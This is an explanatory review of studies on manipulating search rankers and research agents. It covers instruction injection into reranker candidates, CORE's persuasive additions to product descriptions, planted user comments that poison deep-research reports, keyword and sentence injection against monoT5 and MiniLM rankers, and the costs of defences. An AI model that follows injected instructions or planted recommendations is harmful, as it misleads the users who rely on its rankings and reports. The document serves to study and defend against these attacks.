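An irrelevant passage that wins a comparison between four passages may only displace another irrelevant one, which wouldn't make the results page worse. The Queensland group therefore used BM25 to retrieve candidates for the 2019 queries and passed the top 100 to a setwise reranker. They added an instruction to every candidate that human assessors had graded 0 and left the relevant ones unchanged. The table gives nDCG@10, on which BM25 alone scored 0.51.

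| Model | No injection | New task, end | New task, start | New criterion, end | New criterion, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
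| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In every row except the last, the attacked reranker did worse than BM25, so the operator would have gotten better results without the reranker. Placing the instruction at the end caused a larger loss for 14 of the 15 models in the full set, by 0.11 on average.

The Queensland group concludes that more capable models suffer more severe damage. For Qwen, this is partly because the model with 32 billion parameters started with a score 0.17 higher than the model with 0.6 billion. Averaged over the four attacks, both ended near 0.25. For Gemma, the larger model did end up with a lower score than the smaller one, at 0.17 compared with 0.41.

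These losses are unlikely in practice, as the Queensland group acknowledges. An attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A single page does less harm. If one irrelevant page takes first place in a perfect list of ten equally relevant documents, pushing the last one off, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. The page's owner still gets the first place they wanted, so the attack success rate is a better guide to a single attacker's incentive.

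### Following an instruction or reacting to a word

Unlike a prompt word such as "relevant:", an instruction should work only if the model can interpret and act on it. The best evidence comes from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. The new task and the new criterion contain the same marker and address the model in a similar way, but in pairwise ranking one succeeded in almost every case and the other in 3%. Both should have worked if the marker or the unusual text had simply made the passage seem more relevant, so the content of the instruction clearly mattered.

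Flan-T5 barely reacted to instructions, but repeating a single prompt word moved passages dozens of places on monoT5, which belongs to the same T5 family. This is some further evidence that sensitivity to one kind of text doesn't imply sensitivity to the other. The comparison is loose, though, because the two models were trained differently and rank passages in different ways.

Flan-T5 also complicates the distinction, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. That ability may be necessary for instruction injection to work, but it isn't sufficient. The Queensland group suggests that processing the input in both directions stops the model from favouring the most recent text, and that pretraining on passages with missing words helps it detect text that doesn't belong. The group tested neither explanation. Neither study reports testing the marker alone, so it is also unclear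 how much the marker contributed in models on which both instructions worked.

A model that can follow instructions may still react to wording as monoT5 does. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) built short additions to product descriptions one token at a time. They used the model's parameters to find tokens that made it more likely to name the target product first, while favoring fluent text. These additions need not contain a command. On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, products with a 30-token addition had average ranks between 2.4 and 5.3, compared with an expected 5.5 without one. The method resembles Wang, Lyu and Anand's search for words that change a document's rank in a BERT ranker.

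Added text can also give a model reasons to rank a product higher. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a method called CORE, which adds text to a product's description and revises that text until the product ranks well. Some of the additions resemble customer reviews, and others reason step by step towards choosing the product. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, CORE put the target product first in 80% of attempts on average. A favourable review is neither a prompt word nor an instruction, and an honest one would be a legitimate reason to rank a product higher.

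### Getting past the first search

Injected instructions are less successful when the altered document must first be retrieved. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same Queensland group, tested this with Amazon product descriptions. A first search returned ten products, which Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters reranked before recommending three of the top five. The researchers altered the description of the product that had ranked tenth. In one condition they kept that product among the ten candidates, and in the other they ran the first search again on the altered text. The figures are averages over BM25 and a bi-encoder.

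| Added text | Still retrieved after the change | Recommended when kept in the list | Recommended after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (new criterion) | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE, review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| CORE, reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Xing and colleagues' method | 77% | 2% | 2% |

The instruction had nothing to do with the query, so it diluted the product description and made it a poorer match. CORE's reasoning text, the most successful method in the whole system, often repeated the query several times. This repetition was in effect keyword stuffing, and it helped the product get through the first search.

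The loss would probably be smaller in a system that passes 100 candidates to the reranker, because a product could then drop many places and still be included. Yin and colleagues also tested only one language model and one kind of content. But their results show that an attack's success rate on a fixed list can be far higher than its success rate in a complete search system.

### Defences and their costs

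A plain instruction is comparatively easy to detect. Yin and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for injected instructions. When half of the documents contained the new criterion, it caught about 92% of the altered documents and raised no false alarms. The 92% is calculated from its F1 score of 95.6%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. However, Prompt Guard missed nearly all of CORE's reviews and reasoning.

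Retraining Prompt Guard on examples from 104 queries raised its average F1 to 96.9% across seven attacks, including CORE. But the retrained classifier also flagged legitimate products. When one document in ten contained an attack, about 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. That proportion would be higher in a catalogue where attacks are rarer.

A platform can rewrite or shorten every description before ranking, so that it doesn't need to detect persuasive text. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with a filter that uses a language model to score persuasive devices, such as invented endorsements and attacks on rival products. The platform then moves flagged items to the bottom of the list. The comparison used 105 CORE attacks that had pushed a product into the top three.

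| Defence | Attacks blocked | Honest products pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting every description | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cutting every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

SCI-Defense was much less reliable on ordinary web passages, where it detected only 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of review attacks. This filter for persuasion also can't replace a defence against keyword stuffing. It flagged only 1.9% of descriptions the researchers had stuffed with keywords, barely more than the 1.2% of honest texts it flagged by mistake.

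Another approach is to train the reranker to resist manipulation. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, studied pages rewritten to appeal to AI search engines without adding false claims or instructions. They trained a small reranker to place the original page, and other useful pages, above the rewritten copy. They also gave the model that writes the answer guidelines for choosing sources. Together, these measures, which target rewriting rather than instructions, cut the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its use of legitimate sources.

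An operator could instead choose an encoder-decoder model for protection, but it may rank unaltered results less accurately. Flan-T5-XL had an nDCG@10 of 0.69 on those results, compared with 0.75 for the best decoder-only model in the same test. The choice also rules out listwise ranking with the prompt that the Queensland group used. Nobody in these studies wrote an attack specifically for Flan-T5, so its resistance could be narrower than it appears.

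### Research agents and user-written pages

In all the tests so far, the ranker produces a list or a recommendation. A deep-research agent breaks a question into several web searches, selects material from the results and writes a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, May 2026, later revised) examines how easily someone could influence such a report by adding a comment to a public page.

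In one study, three open-source agents that used GPT-4o-mini received 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker could choose a page that appears frequently for a topic without knowing what anyone will ask.

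Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack without altering any live website. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. If the results included the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending an invented product or business. Otherwise, the agent never received the text. The added text was an ordinary recommendation, not an instruction to the model, so it resembled CORE's reviews more than the injected commands.

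| Agent | Received the added text | Cited the altered page | Named the invented product | Named it, if it received the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the text. The detailed results show that this range excludes runs where the search didn't return the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product.

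Longer pages offered only limited protection. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, those words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could draw on them still named the product. The subject mattered more than the page length. With the short snippets, the agents that received the text recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%, though each of these figures comes from a small number of questions.

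After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported similar manipulation and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of them and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the 460.

Blocking all eight user-content sites on Zhang and colleagues' list would stop the attack on those sites. On Co-STORM, it reduced the average number of sources from 12.5 to 10.2 and the quality score, as graded by another language model, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The loss is small, but the researchers warn that the score may not reflect the absence of first-hand experience. Perplexity filters failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for odd language would tend to remove the genuine ones. Having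 a language model check every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated this increase but did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch.

The simulation could not cover commercial agents because their searches run on the companies' own servers. For these agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations to user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research. They did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation or how soon a search engine would index it. They also chose topics on which people often consult online communities, so the rates would probably be lower for questions that official sources dominate.

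The agent's rewriting also makes added text harder for people to notice. In one run, Zhang and colleagues added a single sentence about an invented Mexican restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit page. Co-STORM's report then listed the restaurant after several real ones as "highly recommended", in the same style as the rest of the text and with a numbered citation. A reader would see the planted wording only by opening the Reddit page and finding the comment. The researchers did not show the reports to any readers, so they did not measure how many people would check.

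## The Glasgow workshops: a manipulated result in a search for Tylenol

In November and December 2025, Rezk and colleagues ran three workshops in which 21 people tried out a search engine. In the last of four tasks, one of the results contained injected words. Participants largely accepted it until the facilitators had asked them several times to look more closely. The researchers believe participants were less critical because they had come to trust the ranker during the earlier tasks. The workshops are good evidence that people can overlook keyword injection, but they don't show how often this happens, and trust is only one of several plausible explanations.

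### Participants and preparation

The workshops were participatory audits, in which the people who use a system judge it by standards they set themselves. Audits of search engines usually rely on experts and on measures such as nDCG. The researchers wanted to learn which harms users would find that experts miss, and where users' judgement would fail. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency accepted the paper by Rezk and colleagues in March 2026.

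The researchers recruited through posters and mailing lists at the University of Glasgow. From 32 applicants they chose 21 with a range of ages, occupations and reasons for taking part, and divided them into groups of 4, 9 and 8. Participants had to express an interest in the topic but needed no knowledge of AI or search, and each received £40. Seventeen were under 35, and many were students or university staff, though the groups also included a software engineer, a service designer and a retired educator.

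Each workshop lasted two and a half hours and began with practice in criticising online platforms. Participants first checked TikTok against Article 27(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain in plain language how they recommend content and how users can influence the recommendations. They then scrolled through 50 to 100 live Wikipedia results for "chemist". The results mixed scientists with pharmacies, and the biographies showed little diversity of gender or ethnicity. The facilitators asked whether these were the most relevant results and whether anything was missing.

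Next, participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They mentioned relevance most often, followed by lack of bias, accuracy and control over the ranking. One note said that results should not be driven by marketing. By the time they used the experimental search engine, participants had spent over half an hour questioning rankings.

### Two rankers for "famous doctor"

The search engine's Wikipedia snapshot came from a TREC evaluation of fairness in rankings. Participants used the engine on their own phones or on tablets and wrote comments on printed screenshots. The four tasks, including discussion, took about an hour.

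| Task | Query | Ranking | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | famous doctor | BM25 | Top ten results |
| 2 | famous doctor | BM25, then monoT5 | Top ten results in the same interface |
| 3 | famous doctor | Participants could switch between the two | Extra information, filters and controls |
| 4 | Tylenol | BM25, then monoT5, with one altered page | Top five results in the original interface |

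The researchers chose "famous doctor" because it is hard for a system that only matches words. They expected BM25 to do badly on it, which would make monoT5 look better by comparison. They measured the difference with nDCG and average precision. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of results that are relevant from the top of the list down to each relevant page, then averaging those shares.

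| Query | nDCG, BM25 | nDCG, monoT5 | Average precision, BM25 | Average precision, monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| famous doctor | 0.09 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tylenol | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

For "famous doctor", monoT5's perfect nDCG must refer only to the top of the list, because a perfect order of all 100 candidates would also have given an average precision of 1. Participants saw only the top ten results, so this was enough to impress them. On "Tylenol", the two rankers performed almost equally well. If participants had compared them on that query instead, they would have had much less reason to trust monoT5.

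Participants found BM25 too literal but not deceptive. They praised monoT5 for understanding what they meant, and one said its results were closer to "the common understanding of the world". They still criticised the results, but objected less to irrelevant pages and more to the choice of people. In their notes, participants asked whether all the doctors were dead, whether all were men, and how the system measured fame.

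The third task added information about each article, such as its country and page views, along with filters and an "auto-fairness" button that balanced the groups represented in the results. It also renamed the BM25 ranker "Generic Keyword Search" and the monoT5 ranker "AI-Powered Ranking", so participants began the final task knowing that the more impressive ranker used AI.

### The altered biography

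Tylenol is an American brand of the painkiller paracetamol. The researchers chose it because they thought people would expect a narrow set of results about the product. They altered the Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, an American actress, comedian and television host, by adding "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet. The biography normally ranked 17th, but these words raised it into the top five, to fifth place according to a participant's note. The researchers showed only five results, partly to save time and partly to make the altered one easier to spot.

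The original biography lists Tylenol among the brands that Keaney advertised on television, along with others such as Clorox and Verizon. This probably explains how a comedian's page reached the candidate list and ranked 17th before anyone altered it. The page could be useful to someone interested in the brand's advertising, though not to someone looking for information about the painkiller. A participant who saw "Tylenol" in the snippet could also have attributed it to the list of commercials rather than to manipulation.

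The researchers added all three words together, so nobody can tell which of them raised the page. "Tylenol" was the entire query, so adding it was a form of query insertion. Tamber and Lin found that query insertion could often move a passage from fifth place to first on monoT5-large. The average effects of "relevant" and "true" on monoT5 were much less consistent, and "true" on its own usually lowered a passage on the base model. "Tylenol" may therefore have caused most or all of the rise. Rezk and colleagues don't report how often they added each word or which size of monoT5 they used.

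They could have separated the effects without any participants. Both rankers were deterministic, so the same query and documents always produced the same order. Running the search once with only "Tylenol" added to the page and once with only the two prompt words added would have shown which addition was enough to bring the page into the top five.

The task involved deception, because participants didn't know in advance that one result was false. The university's ethics committee had approved the workshops, and the researchers altered the Wikipedia article only in their own prototype. They told participants about the manipulation at the end of the task, and none expressed distress.

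### Comments before and after prompting

The facilitators told participants to search for "Tylenol", read all five snippets carefully and write observations on a screenshot. The discussion questions were what participants noticed, whether the results were as expected for a pharmaceutical product, and whether any result seemed surprising or out of place.

Participants at first accepted the results as genuine. A note from the third workshop described them as "quite relevant" and praised the mixture of a definition and related topics. This was reasonable for the list as a whole. If the other four results were fully relevant and the biography had taken fifth place from another fully relevant page, nDCG over the five results would still be 0.87. A reader could approve of such a list without considering each result separately.

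Participants doubted the biography only after the facilitators had asked them several times to look more closely at individual results. Rezk and colleagues quote one note from each workshop. In the first workshop's note, a participant asked why the article ranked where it did, which shows only that the rank seemed to need explaining. Of the other two writers, one suspected a hallucination and the other a publicity stunt. The one who suspected a hallucination also pointed out that the snippet mentioned Tylenol twice in the same list of brands.

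None of the three notes mentions "relevant" or "true". Participants may have noticed the repeated brand name but not the prompt words, although the researchers may not have published every comment.

It is also hard to say how much of the noticing was unprompted, because participants were told to read carefully and were asked about surprising results. The researchers do not report which question finally raised doubts or how long it took. They therefore found that mild prompting was often not enough to raise doubts. To test unprompted noticing, they could have given participants an ordinary task, such as finding the safe dose of Tylenol, and recorded whether anyone mentioned the biography.

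After the facilitators revealed the manipulation, participants spoke more about trust. One wrote that they had expected AI to be wiser, and added that it was unfair to expect it to think like a person. Another wrote that AI rankers were easier to manipulate than people might realise and that the article had "obviously" been altered. The group had not rejected the article at first, so hindsight probably influenced this judgement.

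The facilitators' questions may also have shaped these comments. The facilitators asked whether participants would have expected a ranker trained to understand meaning to resist this kind of manipulation, and whether the task had challenged their assumptions about AI. Someone answering these questions would naturally talk about having expected too much, so the answers are weaker evidence of what that person thought when they first read the snippets.

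### How many people might have noticed

Rezk and colleagues report how often each theme occurred in the transcripts and notes, but not how many participants noticed the altered result before or after prompting. "Undetected manipulation & misplaced trust" occurred 18 times, and "recognition of vulnerability after exposure" occurred 11 times. One person can mention a theme several times, so these counts do not measure how many people missed the manipulation or later understood it. Relevance, for example, occurred 22 times as something participants wanted from a search engine, although there were 21 participants.

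The 18 occurrences also combine people's failure to notice the manipulation with a possible reason for it, too much trust in the system. The example given for this theme is a participant's general remark that people using AI take what it gives them "as truth". The remark is about trust and doesn't show whether the participant had noticed the altered biography.

The quoted notes come from three groups, so at least three people, or 14% of the participants, questioned the result after prompting. The actual number could be much higher.

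For the period before prompting, suppose that nobody noticed. Even that result would be compatible with some noticing in a larger population. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the highest rate that remains plausible when none of n independent people shows an effect:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low. With 21 people and α = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133. If more than about 13% of people would notice such a result, the chance that all 21 participants missed it would be less than 5%. Even if one person in ten would notice, it would therefore still be plausible that none of the 21 did.

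The assumption that nobody noticed may be too strong, because the researchers write that participants "largely" accepted the result. If two of the 21 had noticed but not persuaded the others, the same kind of calculation would give an upper limit of 27%.

These figures also treat participants as independent, but people in a group discussion influence each other. If one person points to the biography, everyone else may see the problem, and someone with doubts may say nothing if the first speakers approve of the results. There were only three groups in Glasgow. The more similar the members of a group are, the closer the effective sample size comes to the number of groups, as Littenberg and MacLean (2006) explain in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*.

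| Effective number of independent observations | Highest plausible noticing rate if nobody noticed |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |

We don't know which row is right. Participants had their own devices and wrote their own notes, so they were not completely dependent on one another. But the researchers don't report these notes separately from the discussion, and they can't match some of them to individual people. In its review of focus groups, *Qualitative Research Methods in Chronic Disease* treats the group, rather than the participant, as the unit of analysis and advises that a topic often needs six to eight groups.

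Rezk and colleagues defend the small sample on the grounds that qualitative research puts depth of discussion ahead of statistical generalisation, which is fair. Three groups are enough to show that educated people, reading carefully, can accept an altered result, and their comments show how they explained it to themselves. Estimating what percentage of people would accept it, or establishing what caused the lack of scrutiny, would need a different study.

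### Earned trust and rival explanations

According to the researchers, participants saw monoT5 succeed where BM25 had failed, concluded that it was competent, and so examined its results less critically. The comments on "famous doctor" support the first two steps well. The researchers inferred the third from the order of events, since they did not measure trust separately and had no group that saw the Tylenol results without doing the earlier tasks.

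The researchers' strongest argument is that the setting should have made participants suspicious. Participants had come to audit a search engine, had practised on TikTok and Wikipedia, and had been told to read carefully. If they still accepted the biography, the researchers propose, it was because trust outweighed these reasons for doubt.

But the preparation led participants to suspect particular faults. The discussion of "chemist" drew attention to ambiguous words and to missing groups of people, and participants looked for the same problems in the "famous doctor" results. Nothing before the final task suggested that somebody might have planted words in a page. Rezk and colleagues say that experience conditions users to look for certain errors and overlook others. This could happen even if participants didn't trust monoT5 at all.

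The earlier tasks may also have made a biography seem normal. When participants searched for "famous doctor", a page full of biographies was the clearest sign that monoT5 was returning relevant results. Shortly afterwards, they saw another biography from the same system. They may have learned that this search engine often returns pages about people, which is different from learning that it is reliable.

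Other explanations don't depend on the earlier tasks. Keaney really had advertised Tylenol, so the page was visibly connected to the query. If it was in fifth place, as the participant's note indicates, it was also the last result on the page. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) found that students strongly favoured higher results even when they were less relevant, so people may have paid less attention to the last one. People in Glasgow may also not have known an American painkiller brand well enough to judge what belonged in the results. The researchers acknowledge that their queries may not have matched participants' expertise.

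The study also cannot separate trust earned through good results from trust in AI itself. By the last task, participants had seen the label "AI-Powered Ranking", and several later commented on AI in general. They might have deferred to any system with that label, even one they had never used. Tiredness may also have played a part, since this was the fourth search task in about an hour.

Different comparison groups would help to separate these explanations.

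| Change to the workshop | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Start with the Tylenol task | Whether the earlier tasks reduce noticing |
| Show the Tylenol results without injected words | How often people suspect an unaltered result |
| Remove the "AI-Powered Ranking" label | Whether the label encourages trust |
| Alter a page that has no connection with Tylenol | Whether the partial match protected the biography |
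| Let monoT5 perform badly in the earlier tasks | Whether good performance matters, or only practice |

Such a study would need more people to compare rates of noticing. For example, it would need about 39 independent participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a small study can include an unaltered page. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski randomly assigned 25 students in Germany to see Google's results in their original order, with the first two swapped, or with all ten reversed. The students did not know about the changes. Those with reversed results looked at each page for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for those with the original order.

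The eye-tracker recorded this extra attention without anyone asking whether a result looked odd. Pan and colleagues also found that students examined poor results more closely, though they were still less successful than students with normal results. Reversing a whole page is a much larger change than promoting one biography, so the Tylenol page might not have measurably slowed people down. But comparing viewing times would have tested directly whether people who had come to trust monoT5 examined its results less.

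Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether a system's early performance affects later trust. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were correct and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw them last. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

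The more knowledgeable participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust but lowered it when the mistakes appeared, and 21 of 28 described such a decline afterwards. Those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust, and their trust mostly stayed low even though the later labels were all correct. Novices trusted the system in both cases, and the order of the labels made no significant difference to their ratings.

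The earned-trust explanation doesn't fully fit either group. The knowledgeable participants formed trust early but still reacted to later mistakes. The novices' trust wasn't earned, because they trusted the classifier even when it had started badly. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise the errors. Participants in Glasgow might have been in a similar position if they didn't know which pages to expect for Tylenol.

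The comparison with the insect study has limits. A long run of wrong labels is easier to notice than one altered search result, and nobody in that study first used a worse system that made the classifier look good. Trust ratings also don't measure whether someone would spot a particular manipulation. Still, the study shows why the missing comparison group matters, since people can accept a system's mistakes because they lack the knowledge to see them, whatever the system did earlier.

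### Requests for explanation and redress

Participants were clearer about what they wanted from a search engine than about what had gone wrong in the Tylenol search. During the tasks, the researchers gave them a diagram of the search system showing the document collection, the ranking model, the ranking logic and the interface. Participants used yellow notes to mark where they needed more information and green notes to propose changes.

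Participants asked many questions about the source of the information. One participant with experience in education recalled teaching students to check who had made a website. The example was a page of terrible claims about Nelson Mandela that turned out to come from the Ku Klux Klan. Others asked how and by what standards the system ranked articles, or wanted filters and a way to adjust the ranking. One suggested an "AI authenticity score" to show users whether AI had been involved.

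Participants also wanted to act on what they learned. A note from the first workshop contained a proposal for a way to report irrelevant or harmful results. The extra controls in the third task helped participants recognise bias, but one participant compared filtering the results to "adding tape" over a problem that had started much earlier. Rezk and colleagues warn that information without any means of redress can create an illusion of accountability, because users can see a problem but can't correct it.

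The facilitators invited some of these requests. After revealing the manipulation, they asked which mechanisms participants would want if they came across a manipulated result in a real search engine. They also used keyword injection as the opening example in the later discussion of the effects of search. The researchers' final list of harms includes susceptibility to manipulation and unfair advantages for AI-optimised content. Participants may well have been concerned about both, but the workshops don't show that they would have raised either without prompting.

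The proposed tools would also differ in how well they dealt with a page like Keaney's. Showing the source might have made matters worse, because the name "Wikipedia" would have reassured many people. On a real wiki, the page's edit history would be more useful, because it would show when someone added the words. An explanation of the ranking might list "Tylenol" as the main reason for the page's position, which would seem normal in a search for Tylenol. If it also listed "relevant" and "true", an attentive user might wonder why those words affected the result.

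A reporting button can work even if only a few people notice the problem. Suppose 2% of searchers would recognise an altered result and report it. If 100 people saw the result independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The search provider would then have to separate that report from mistaken complaints about genuine pages. The workshops didn't include an unaltered Tylenol page for comparison, so their results can't be used to estimate how many mistaken complaints to expect.

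## How people rate fluent sentences added to raise a rank

The Glasgow researchers added single words to a biography, and one participant found the snippet oddly worded. Since 2023, other researchers have tested a less conspicuous kind of keyword injection, in which software adds a complete sentence written to fit the page. Only a few people have rated the results. In the most careful test, raters found passages with an added sentence suspicious more often than unaltered passages, but less often than passages with the query pasted in front.

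### Why researchers turned to whole sentences

Older methods leave traces that both software and readers can find. The word search that Wang, Lyu and Anand used on a BERT ranker can put a string of word fragments at the start of a passage. PRADA, which replaces words with synonyms, can choose words that don't fit. In an example from Bigdeli and colleagues, it changed a health care "provider" to a "purveyor" and "minerals" to "metallurgical". Pasting the query in front of a passage keeps the grammar intact, but a filter can catch it by looking for an exact copy of the query.

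Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, tried to avoid such traces with a method called IDEM. A language model writes short sentences that connect the query with the passage, and software inserts the one that best combines a high relevance score with a good fit to the surrounding text, leaving the original wording unchanged. EMPRA (Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024) also uses the top-ranked result for the query to guide the new sentence's topic. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, built CRAFT, the most recent of the three methods, by training a language model on sentences that had already raised other passages' ranks.

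A fluent sentence need not be true or useful. Bigdeli and colleagues describe a passage on nutrition in pregnancy that ranked 91st for a question about whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. IDEM added a confusing claim about children that nothing in the passage supported, and the passage rose to second place. EMPRA added a sentence that mostly restated the passage, which raised it to first place. Pasting in the query also raised it to first place. A classifier that checks whether text is well formed accepted all three versions. None of the human evaluations included a separate question about whether the added sentence was true.

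### Three rounds of human ratings

Chen and colleagues selected 32 altered passages for each method and 32 unaltered ones, mixed them and divided them into two groups. Two people rated each group, though it is unclear whether the same pair rated both. The raters were computer science graduate students who understood how ranking attacks work. They judged whether each passage had been attacked or was normal.

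For the first version of the EMPRA paper, in December 2024, Bigdeli and colleagues showed two raters one query and one passage at a time. The raters judged whether the passage appeared manipulated and scored its fluency from 1 to 5. They rated 32 passages for each method, as in the IDEM study.

Bigdeli and colleagues redid this evaluation for the 2026 journal version with two new raters, a graduate student and an undergraduate, both from outside computer science. The raters trained with a written guide and a quiz, neither of which used examples from any of the attack methods. They then judged whether each passage appeared natural and trustworthy for the query, without knowing which passages were unaltered. Signs of a problem included awkward insertions, redundant content and unnatural phrasing.

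The table shows how often raters judged the text normal or natural. The figure in brackets is Cohen's kappa for the two raters.

| Text | IDEM study, 2023 | EMPRA, first version, 2024 | EMPRA, journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69% (0.44) | 50% (0.29) | 75% (0.50) |
| Query in front | 36% (0.55) | 50% (0.50) | 47% (0.62) |
| IDEM, up to 100 candidate sentences | 78% (0.11) | not tested | not tested |
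| IDEM, up to 500 candidate sentences | 64% (0.54) | 63% (0.20) | 55% (0.56) |
| EMPRA | not tested | 59% (0.48) | 58% (0.56) |
| Wang and colleagues' word search | 50% (0.43) | 47% (0.01) | 16% (0.53) |

With 32 passages and two raters, each percentage represents only 64 judgements. In the 2023 study, raters accepted unaltered text 44 times, text altered by the stronger version of IDEM 41 times, and text altered by the weaker version 50 times. Both versions' differences from the unaltered text could easily be chance.

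The weaker version also had the lowest agreement in that study. A kappa of 0.11 implies that the two raters gave the same answer for about 22 of the 32 passages and that both suspected only about two. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people will find it hard to agree about alterations that are hard to see. But with agreement this low, another pair of raters might have produced a figure quite different from 78%.

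The 2024 results are harder to interpret. Raters marked half of the unaltered passages as manipulated, which probably means they couldn't judge manipulation reliably. Their agreement on fluency was barely better than chance for both unaltered and EMPRA passages. Bigdeli and colleagues concluded that several methods, including EMPRA, produced text that was less noticeable than the originals and so kept readers' confidence, but the originals contained no manipulation to notice.

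With trained raters, EMPRA went from nine points above the unaltered passages to 17 points below them. Its score hardly changed between the two versions of the paper, but the score for unaltered passages rose from 50% to 75%. EMPRA's average fluency score was also lower, at 3.27 compared with 3.52.

The 17-point gap corresponds to 48 favourable judgements for the originals and 37 for EMPRA. If all the judgements were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But both raters judged the same passages, so the judgements were not independent, and the evidence that people can tell the difference is only suggestive. Bigdeli and colleagues report a significance test comparing EMPRA with text rewritten by GPT-4, but none comparing EMPRA with the originals.

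Even the trained raters were suspicious of one in four unaltered passages. Text on the web is often clumsy, repetitive or cut off mid-thought, so a person looking for signs of manipulation will find some. Many of the 42% of judgements that went against EMPRA's passages might therefore have been the same if the passages had not been altered.

Bigdeli and colleagues say such attacks aim to produce text that neither readers nor software can detect, but they report only automatic measures of CRAFT's output and no human ratings. Those measures can't show whether people would find CRAFT's sentences more or less suspicious than EMPRA's.

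### Rank gains compared with a pasted query

The IDEM and EMPRA studies used the same main ranker, a MiniLM cross-encoder that reordered BM25's top 1,000 passages. For each query, both studies altered five passages ranked between 51st and 100th and the five ranked last. The table gives the mean rank change and, in brackets, the share of passages that reached the top ten.

| Added text | Passages ranked 51–100 | Passages ranked 996–1,000 |
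|---|---|---|
| Query in front | +70.3 (87%) | +955.1 (48%) |
| IDEM, up to 500 candidates | +70.3 (87%) | +933.0 (54%) |
| EMPRA | +72.5 (96%) | +948.4 (65%) |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | +49.9 (65%) | +873.8 (29%) |
| PRADA | +23.2 (4%) | +65.2 (0%) |

Pasting in the query worked about as well as IDEM for passages in the upper group. EMPRA did better at reaching the top ten, especially from the bottom of the list. But human raters in the 2026 evaluation accepted EMPRA's passages only modestly more often, in 37 of 64 judgements compared with 30 for passages with a pasted query. On this evidence, EMPRA would help an attacker more with raising a passage's rank than with avoiding readers' suspicion.

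Both methods achieved these gains under favourable conditions. To choose the best sentence, they used a helper model trained on the target ranker's results for 6,837 queries. When the helper was trained on a different set of questions and answers, the share of upper-group passages that reached the top ten fell from 96% to 74% for EMPRA and from 87% to 65% for IDEM. The passages were also short, so one sentence made up a large part of each. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, real documents can be much longer, and an altered document must still be returned by the first search.

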